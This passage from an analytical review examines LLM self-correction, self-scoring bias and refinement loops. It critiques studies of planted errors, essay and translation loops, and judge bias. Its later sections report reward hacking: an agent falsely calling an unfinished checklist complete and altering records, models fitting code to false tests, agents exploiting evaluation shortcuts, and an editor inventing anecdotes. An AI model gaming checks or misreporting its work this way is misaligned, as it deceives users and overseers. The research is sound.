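| 286 trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| 1,313 grade-school maths problems, errors written by GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| 448 harder maths problems, errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui also ran the test on two of Tyen and colleagues' puzzles. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the flawed solution came from the user and 9.6% when it appeared as the model's own.

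The model solved the same problems with the same errors in view, so a lack of ability can't explain this gap. Tsui concludes that the models often have the ability to correct an error but that nothing triggers it. Adding "Wait", which contains no information about the error, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five datasets for fine-tuning ordinary chat models, the median number of words such as "Wait" or "However" per example was zero, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets that reasoning models had generated. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the reasoning-model data also reduced the blind spot.

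Tsui also changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tsui measured how these differ on average between the two versions of the test, then shifted them towards the version in which the user makes the error. With this shift, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on grade-school maths after an error in its own reply 25.8% of the time, up from 1.9%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

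As Tsui acknowledges, the comparison changes both who appears to have written the error and whether the model's turn is about to start or already under way. A model may stop after "The answer is 3" because it looks like a complete reply, whoever seems to have written it. The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can be large even when a model has little ability to correct errors. On the harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own reply. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed on most of the problems either way.

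For anyone who wants to use "Wait" in practice, the main limitation is that every answer in the test is wrong. The test therefore measures how many wrong answers the word repairs (w) but not how many right ones it would spoil (r). A prompt can spoil more answers than it repairs. In Huang and colleagues' test, the "find problems" prompt roughly halved GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

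Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread inside a model. They represent the model's internal state at step t as a vector hₜ. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small error in the state grows or shrinks from one step to the next, and the product of these matrices over all T steps, F, describes the overall change. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, errors fade if ρ is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1.

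They make two claims. The first is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. The second is that a word like "Wait" triggers correction if and only if κ, a measure of how strongly the word changes the internal state, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

These claims are inconsistent. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word that changes the state at all should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there, but by their first claim, there is a blind spot for "Wait" to remove only when ρ is 1 or more. Their check against Tsui's result uses ρ = 0.95, where there should be no blind spot. The proof of the second claim also requires κ to be below the threshold at the start and above it at the end.

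The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The main results give a blind spot of 64.5% for uncorrected output across four models, but the rates listed for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. Errors that grow inside a model may still be harder to correct, but this paper gives little reason to believe that they explain the blind spot.

### Detection rates without any right answers

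*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on their own errors. Three older models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li kept the wrong answers. The models then judged whether these answers were correct. In separate tests, they tried to correct the answers without a hint, with a hint about which step was wrong, or over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

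| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired, no hint | Repaired, with hint | Repaired, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10.1% of its errors, compared with 81.5% for GPT-3.5, but repaired slightly more of them. Li concludes that detection and repair are largely independent. This is possible, because a model that solves a problem again may get it right without noticing the error. But detection rates on wrong answers alone are hard to interpret, since a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may be good at spotting errors or may just tend to call answers wrong, and Claude may approve nearly everything.

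Li also reports a paradox, in which the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired the smallest share of its errors (five of 30), and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models, so there may be no paradox. As evidence for deeper errors, Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading or wrongly setting up the problem, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. But the models classified their own errors, and the 44% can't cover all 30 of DeepSeek-Chat's errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%.

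The hints in this test were the model's own guesses about where the error was, which may explain why the results seem to contradict Tyen and colleagues. A wrong guess directs the model to a step that was correct. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, although DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from five to eight.

Li tested only wrong answers, so the study cannot show whether any of these revisions would raise accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers, and spoiling 1.1% of them with the same prompt would cancel out its five repairs. For GPT-3.5, the break-even rate is 13.6%. The high repair rates over three rounds are no easier to interpret, because each round could also spoil right answers.

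### Reasoning models and unprompted doubt

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply. They often write "Wait" without anyone adding it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote it as the first word after 73% of the errors in grade-school maths.

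*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of correction during reasoning. In reactive correction, the model revises its work after a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In proactive correction, the model questions an earlier step even though no error is visible. The distinction matters because many wrong solutions stay consistent from one step to the next, so the model has no contradiction to react to.

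One study used GPT-5 to pick out solutions in which a model started down a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Six ordinary models corrected themselves this way in fewer than 1% of their 4,800 attempts at maths problems, and the corrections were almost always reactive. Four open reasoning models did so between 622 and 755 times each, and 22% to 35% of their corrections were proactive.

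On average, only 24% of the proactive signals of doubt occurred in a wrong solution, and larger models were no more precise. Kim and colleagues argue that an unreliable signal is still better than none. Whether this is true depends on what happens in the other 76% of cases. The model may confirm the step and use only some extra tokens, or it may abandon a correct solution. The count of corrections doesn't show how often each happens, because GPT-5 selected only corrections that ended in a right answer.

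In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues prevented two DeepSeek reasoning models from using nine words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Accuracy fell by around 10%. This is better evidence of doubt's net effect because the test covered whole sets of problems, including any where doubt would have spoiled a right answer. On balance, doubt seems to have helped these models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the words have other uses and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways.

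They also tested whether inserting an expression of doubt helps ordinary models. They cut off wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models partway through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This recovered around 15% of the wrong solutions. Without the phrase, recovery was close to zero when they cut the solution off 90% of the way through, so the phrase did more than give the model another attempt. But 15% is far below the 50% to 96% that Tsui found with "Wait". The two studies used different problems, models and errors, which here were the models' own.

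### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A planted error often interrupts a solution that the model could have completed correctly. But the model produced its own error as a likely continuation, and whatever led to that error may lead to it again when the model reviews its work.

Tsui tested this by presenting small models with their own errors as if they had come from the user. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. When the user's message contained a planted error in grade-school maths, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer 89.5% of the time. For its own errors on a mixed set of maths problems, it did so 6.4% of the time, or 12.5% without the olympiad-level problems. Harder problems probably account for some of this difference. Still, the figures suggest that these models have an unused ability to correct only a small part of their own errors. For the rest, Tsui notes that the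 test cannot show whether the ability is missing.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. In one case, the slip led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. The DeepSeek models recovered in this way on 55% to 78% of grade-school problems, but explicitly corrected the slip on fewer than 6%. Without planted errors, such recoveries occurred on at most 1.9% of problems. Most of that reasoning was already correct, so it is fairer to count only the problems where the reasoning was wrong, but even then the final answer was right on only 0% to 11%.

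Phan and colleagues interpret the recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors, but the model could instead be ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again. They tested this by hiding the question, which left the model only the faulty reasoning to work from, and some recoveries remained. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies such cases by whether the model silently bypasses the planted error, corrects it or carries it forward, and reports correction in 27% of continuations. Bypassing and correcting both lead to the right answer, so a test that scores only final answers, as Tsui's does, may overstate how often models find the error.

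Most closed models do not let outsiders write the beginning of a reply, so tests with planted errors mainly use open models. Tsui also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which had blind-spot rates of 52.5% and 41.4%, but both models are now old. Applying any of these rates to the strongest reasoning models of 2026 would be risky.

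## Human ratings of text that a model edits and scores itself

An essay has no answer key, so only readers can tell whether a revision improved it. Pan and colleagues hired 23 raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The raters were native English speakers who taught in the humanities or had a humanities degree, and they first completed a trial round with essays of known quality. They then rated essays that had gone through five rounds of editing, in which the same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both edited and scored the essay. Both models are now old, but few studies have compared a model's scores for its own edits with this many human ratings.

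### Five rounds of editing

The experiment started with 23 personal essays for college applications, collected in 2019, so people almost certainly wrote them without a language model. The rubric had four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. Models and people scored each item from 1 to 10 and then gave an overall score. The author and the judge had different instructions, and neither prompt mentioned that the other was a language model.

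Each role could see either one or three previous rounds, which gives four combinations. Each model edited 23 essays under each combination, producing 92 sequences of drafts, or 460 edited essays. Three people rated each essay on its own, without seeing the comments that had led to it, and nobody rated two drafts from the same sequence.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other items, the human scores stopped improving after one round or got worse towards the end. GPT-4's scores for its own edits were also too high, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising by the end.

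Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings before the loop started would have revealed little, since the two agreed on the original essays. Small checks can mislead even without a loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

In one of the two published transcripts, GPT-3.5 edits an essay about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. The first edit rephrases the essay almost sentence by sentence and adds no events, but the judge raises the score for details from 5 to 8. After the second edit, the judge gives only praise, and the author returns the essay unchanged. The judge then repeats its previous comments word for word, adds two suggestions, and lowers the same essay's score for details from 9 to 7.

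The GPT-4 transcript starts with a general essay about happiness. The judge's feedback is to add personal anecdotes, and the author adds a made-up one about a hard semester "during my college years", although the essay is for a college application. The score for depth rises from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author adds a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, who is also not in the original essay.

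The rubric had no item for truthfulness, so human raters who followed it had no reason to deduct points for invented events and no way to recognise them. By the definition of reward hacking that Pan and colleagues use, an edit like this counts as an improvement if both scores rise. By the other definition, the fabrication is a side effect. The smaller gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ones therefore doesn't mean that its edits were harmless. (How often either model invented events is a separate question, which two transcripts can't answer.)

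### Shared and separate histories

With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores depended on how many previous rounds the author and judge each saw. The judge's scores clearly exceeded the human scores when both saw one round, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a history matters more than its length, because these mixed settings contain more history than the one where both see a single round.

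The significance tests are not enough to support this conclusion. Each setting had only 23 essays, and essay ratings are noisy. If the difference between the judge's score and the average human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across essays, the standard error of the average gap is 1.5/√23, or about 0.3 points, and a true gap of half a point could easily fail to reach significance. The two settings' gaps also need to be compared directly, because finding a significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in the other doesn't establish that the gaps differ.

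It is also unclear how a shared history could have this effect. A judge that sees one previous round gets the same kind of input whether the author sees one round or three, so sharing could matter only by changing the drafts the author writes, and perhaps the comments on those drafts.

The evidence that the conversation history affects scores at all is stronger. Pan and colleagues had another copy of the judge score the same drafts without that history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The drafts and the model's weights were the same, so the inflated scores must have depended on the history, which only the judge in the loop could see.

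One possible reason is that the judge rewards edits that follow its advice. In the GPT-4 transcript, it recommends adding an anecdote and then praises "the addition of a personal anecdote". A reader who hasn't seen the recommendation can only judge whether the anecdote improves the essay. But this doesn't explain the difference between shared and mixed histories, since the judge could see its previous comments in every setting.

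### Do the author and judge share blind spots?

Pan and colleagues suggest instead that, because the same model writes and judges the essays, it may misread the rubric in the same way in both roles. Its edits would then move the essays towards what it wrongly rates as good.

If shared weights were enough to inflate the scores, the copy of the judge without the history should also have given inflated scores, since it had the same weights. Instead, its average matched the human average, though it could still have been wrong about individual essays. At most, the history may bring out a weakness that the editor and the judge share.

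Pan and colleagues did not test a judge from a different company on the same history. If such a judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, that would support shared blind spots as the explanation. If its scores also rose, the cause would more likely be something in the conversation that affects language models in general.

A training experiment suggests that a different judge may not be much protection. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to maths problems. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. A judge from another family, Qwen3-4B, accepted 34.5% of the wrong answers before training and 61.7% afterwards. The same thing happened in one of the two other runs that Qwen judged. The result shows that two model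 families can share a weakness. It doesn't settle what would happen with the essays, because changing a model's weights may produce stronger exploits than five rounds of editing.

### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed a longer loop. They had six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini, translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and revise the translations for ten rounds. The model listed the errors in each translation and lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so scores ran from 0 down to −25. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true quality:

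Bias = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Qᵢ).

The average can be zero even when the errors are lopsided, for example when a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. They therefore added a second measure, distance skewness. With xᵢ = Sᵢ − Qᵢ, it is

1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|,

where the sums run over all pairs. It is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if they are all the same size and in the same direction.

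For most of the study, Q came from BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a reference translation. The models' translations did not improve by this measure, but the models' own scores for them rose. As a check, one graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first revision and from the tenth round. Measured against these ratings, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's bias grew from 19.6 to 21.9, but the maximum is 25, so it had little room to grow. The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

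One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human rater scored −11. After two revisions, the translation included "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this version a perfect 0, but the human rater still gave it −11.

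Automatic measures of fluency and understandability did improve over the rounds. This resembles the result for the college essays, where only grammar and punctuation kept improving. In both cases, the models seem to have polished the language without fixing the more important problems.

Part of the growth in self-bias comes from how the loop selected revisions. It kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the score of the kept version could never fall, even if its quality did. A judge whose errors average out to zero will still overrate the drafts it selects, because selection favours drafts whose scores are too high by chance.

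Another experiment in the paper shows the effect of selection without revision. Three open models produced several independent translations of each Yoruba sentence and picked the one they scored highest. For Llama-2-7B, the bias was 8.8 with a single translation, 14.1 with a choice of four and 20.9 with a choice of 32. The other two models also had a larger bias with 32 translations than with one.

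This may also explain an apparent conflict with the essay study. The judge in the translation loop saw only the source text and the current translation, yet its bias grew, while the essay judge without the history stayed close to the human raters. But the essay judge had no influence on which drafts were kept, whereas the translation loop tended to keep translations that its judge overrated. A loop can thus inflate its scores through what the judge sees or through which drafts the loop keeps, and removing the history addresses only the first.

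Xu and colleagues found that a model can really improve its text despite self-bias. When asked to write a text using a set of given concepts, GPT-3.5 included all of them in roughly 2% of cases at first and about 20% by the fifth round. However, it greatly overestimated its progress, and actual progress stalled after the fifth round.

They also replaced the model's feedback on the Yoruba translations with error reports from a program that had access to the reference translation (oracle feedback). The reports described the errors but did not correct them. All three models improved, and on the sentence about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. GPT-4 could evidently write a better translation when given a description of the errors in its first one.

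### How strongly do models prefer their own text?

A simpler explanation for the inflated scores would be self-preference, meaning that a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Higher scores for a model's own outputs aren't enough to establish self-preference, because those outputs may be better. In the study of translation loops, some evidence came from translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated these translations, but underrated them less or began to overrate them after paraphrasing them. The paraphrased translations were worse than the originals, but the models gave them higher scores.

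*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three other models to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers. The measure is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that answer. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

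The difference was generally larger for small models, at 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that larger models have less self-preference, but a weak judge can get a high value just by guessing. A model that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so if the panel preferred those answers 8% of the time, the model would appear to have a self-preference of 42 points. The panel's verdicts also matched human ones on only 74 of 100 test comparisons.

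Style seems to account for some of the effect. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training models to reason did not reliably remove the effect. A reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B still preferred its own answers 4.8 points more often than the panel did.

For *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), human raters provided the standard. They scored answers by nine models to 596 prompts, three raters to an answer, and the same nine models acted as judges. The analysis predicts a model's score for an answer from

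α + δ + βS + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a related model),

plus a term for the quality being rated. Here S is the human score, not the judge's. The term δ captures how lenient a judge is overall, and β how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference is γ, the extra credit for its own answers at the same human score.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers significantly higher than the answers deserved. The effect was small, similar in size to the 0.02-point difference between the two models' scores, and most scores were between 0.9 and 1. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers significantly too low. The GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family may not remove the bias.

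Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues' measure of self-bias counts leniency as bias. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the bias at the start of the loop, but it does not explain why the bias grows, because an equally lenient judge would raise its scores by the same amount in every round.

A model's fixed preference for its own writing is a poor explanation for the essay results. People wrote the original essays and the model wrote all the later versions, so a fixed preference would raise the score only once, after the first edit. The preference should also have affected the judge that did not see the history.

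### A label that says "your own"

Chae, Kim and colleagues looked for self-preference in newer models by removing writing style from the task. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of characters and events. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

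Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. But other models also gave high ratings to some of these models, such as Kimi K2.6, so some of this reflects quality. Controlling for quality and each judge's harshness left an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Excluding two models that gave nearly everything the same scores reduced it to 0.003. Individual models still differed greatly, with some favouring themselves and others doing the opposite.

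In a second experiment, the models rated selections labelled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The table shows the average differences in points.

| Judge | Own minus others' selections, no label | Change with "your own" label | Change with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
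| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten models gave higher ratings with the "your own" label than with the other label, by 0.43 points on average. Who actually made the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points). In a follow-up with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

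This matters for refinement loops because many of them use prompts that say the model is reviewing its own work. Tsui also found, in tests with planted errors, that models treat text differently depending on whose turn it appears in. The label experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show which of the labelled scores was closer to the truth. It also has limited relevance to the college essays, because the prompts there did not identify the author as the same model. A constant label, like a constant self-preference, could raise scores but not make them keep rising.

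### Earlier scores in the judge's prompt

The history of a loop also contains earlier scores, which a judge might stick to. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 20 fixed texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also described the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random one below the pass mark, unrelated to the text.

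The extra information lowered the average score for all eight models, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The prompt also gave the attempt number, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the previous score caused. In one test with GPT-4.1, changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made hardly any difference. In another, a higher previous score led to a higher new one.

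If judges stick to earlier scores, a judge that starts at the human level should raise its scores more slowly than it otherwise would, so this tendency does not seem to explain inflation. It could, however, help keep scores high once they have risen. That would fit the last round of the GPT-3.5 essays, where the human scores fell and the judge's did not. Testing this would require showing judges high earlier scores, and Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low ones.

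Showing a model an earlier verdict can make it less likely to correct a mistake. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 business messages that an older model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier verdict, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong category as the previous result.

Instructions to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.46 points with such a warning and by 0.43 without it. Asking the model to go through the rubric step by step increased the drop to 0.63. On messages the older model had categorised correctly, a false earlier verdict lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points, and the warning removed this loss. A more direct remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt unless the judge needs them for its task.

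## Loops that respond to tests, scores and other signals from an environment

A model that rereads its own program can rely only on its own judgment. Running the program can reveal errors that the model would never have noticed, so researchers often turn to external feedback when intrinsic self-correction fails. If a correct test expects 8 and the program returns 7, the program is wrong. Passing the test does not show that the program is correct, because a wrong program can also return 8 for that input. In Reflexion, some wrong programs passed tests that the model had written.

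Repetition makes this weakness more serious. Suppose that each attempt at a task has a probability p of passing because it solves the task, and a probability q of passing because it exploits a flaw in the test. A single attempt ends in an exploit with probability q. A loop that stops at the first pass, after at most k attempts, does so with probability

q/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ),

which approaches q/(p + q) as k grows. With p at 20% and q at 1%, about 5% of long loops end in an exploit. If the task is so hard that p is only 0.2%, the figure is 83%, although the flaw is no easier to find. Feedback also changes both probabilities between attempts, so the formula is only a rough guide. A good error message raises p. A bare score may raise q instead, if working out what earns points is easier than doing the task.

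### A task that only gaming can pass

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a task where p is zero. A user asks an agent to check whether the team completed a checklist before starting an expensive training run. Some items that were the agent's responsibility are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reporting that the list is complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, the agent sees its value and is asked to reflect on how to do better. It then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt.

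The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the rates are now of historical interest. The models gamed the task by reporting unfinished work as finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,240 single attempts, but did so in 2% of 512 loops. Among the stronger models, the rate in loops reached 97%. The researchers separately tracked whether the agent also altered the record that would have exposed the false report.

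This compares several attempts with one, so some increase is expected. More attempts can't explain all of the increase for GPT-4o-mini. It had no successes in 10,240 attempts, so its true rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%, and ten independent attempts would produce a success less than 0.3% of the time. The single-attempt rate matters more for the stronger models. o1-mini gamed 1.1% of single attempts, which would give about 10% over ten independent attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues list no single-attempt rate for o1-preview. They also didn't test a loop that showed the reward without asking for reflection, or the reverse, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

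The reward was also misleading. According to the prompt, it came from a model that favours helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, and correct answers would score highest. An agent that reports truthfully and gets −1 therefore has some reason to think it made a mistake. In one transcript, the agent responds to a low reward by planning to deceive the user, which clearly puts the reward above the truth. It is not clear that the agent does so in the others, where it tries to complete the remaining items even though, according to the prompt, it is too late.

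McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that only gaming could earn a high reward in their tasks. The 97% measures how often a capable model games a task when the loop rejects every honest answer. It doesn't measure how often loops go wrong when honest work can succeed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also found the gaming strategy in the milder tasks, such as overrating a user's bad poetry, but neither altered its own reward function in the most serious task, at least without fine-tuning on the outputs of such loops.

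### Programs revised to fit false tests

A faulty test can stop the loop from accepting an honest solution to a programming problem. *COBALT*, which is mainly about a training method, includes an experiment on this with 184 competition problems. Each problem had four public tests and a set of hidden ones. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, which made both wrong. For eight rounds, the model wrote a program, saw one public test that the program failed, and revised it. The researchers used the hidden tests, which remained correct, to measure true quality.

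Two of the four public tests are wrong, and the model sees only the tests that its program fails. A correct program fails only the two wrong tests, so once a model has solved the problem, every test it sees is wrong. This makes the setting harsher than the researchers suggest when they describe it as having a few bad tests among mostly good ones.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

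| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 7 | After 8 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 78.1 | −5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 | −25.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.1 | 34.7 | −10.3% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 25.0 | −17.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to revise code | 47.0 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 41.4 | −11.8% |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained to revise code | 40.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 35.3 | −12.5% |

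All six models lost accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell 11 points after its first revision, so it must have broken at least 13% of its correct programs in that round. Its accuracy then alternated between about 79% after even-numbered revisions and about 74% after odd-numbered ones. The researchers explain that GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a false test, then change it back when a good test failed. Its final score would have been lower if the experiment had stopped one round earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built on its mistakes.

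Whether revision helped or hurt depended on the accuracy of the tests. Under the same procedure but with correct tests, the Qwen model trained to revise code improved from 46.6% to 56.9% over eight rounds on the full set of 250 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept improving.

In one example, the program has to decide whether a number is prime. A false test requires it to accept 0, and the model adds a special case for 0. Such hard-coded answers were fairly rare in most models. More often, the model treated its first reading of the problem as mistaken and rewrote the program to solve a different one. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify these cases, and for most models it put 40% to 70% of them in this second category. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples.

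Whether this should count as reward hacking is debatable. It fits the definition, since the public score rises while true quality falls. But a programmer who trusts a test is not necessarily cheating, because a test is also a statement of what the user wants. In the prime number example, the model openly wrote in the revised code's comments that it returns True for 0 because of the feedback. These models seem to be relying too much on the tests more than trying to deceive, although both lead to a wrong program that scores better on the tests.

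The researchers reduced the problem by including false tests in the training data. The Qwen model's accuracy then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight rounds of misleading feedback, instead of falling. The number of revisions that fitted a false test fell from 855 to 85. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems with correct tests, the model scored about half a point lower than the version without this training. The difference is small, but a drop is plausible because a model trained to resist false tests may sometimes ignore a correct one.

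The researchers also conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, because ordinary training raised the number of such revisions by Qwen from 229 to 855. But a revision counts only if the program passes all the good public tests, and a model that programs better will pass them more often. The relative loss on hidden tests hardly changed (10.3% before training and 11.8% after). The models may have become much better at programming and only slightly more likely to be misled.

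### Shortcuts that an agent could leave alone

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks that offered an honest way to make progress and a shortcut that scored better. The agents edited a prediction program, ran a fixed evaluator to score it on a public test set, and repeated this until their time was up. The researchers then scored the final program on hidden data where the shortcut no longer worked.

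In one task, the data came in groups, such as several measurements from the same device. Each value to predict had the form

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is a list of 50 known features, β gives their weights, and bₑ is an offset that all measurements in group e share. The features reveal nothing about bₑ. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a group's earlier values and recover the offset. The hidden data contained only new groups, for which nobody could know bₑ. A second task allowed the same kind of lookup through near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could do no better than 50%.

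Two language models judged whether each final program relied on a shortcut, and classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs included a warning against shortcuts such as overlapping groups and duplicates. The table gives the percentage of runs classed as reward hacking.

| Agent | All runs | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
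| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |

In runs without the warning, it seems harsh to count every use of a shortcut as hacking. The instructions always banned using the test labels except through the evaluator, but they did not ban using a group's training data. If the user wanted predictions for devices already in the data, estimating each device's offset would be good practice. The runs with a warning are better evidence, and 54.0% of those still counted as hacking. The warning made a large difference only for GPT-5.4.

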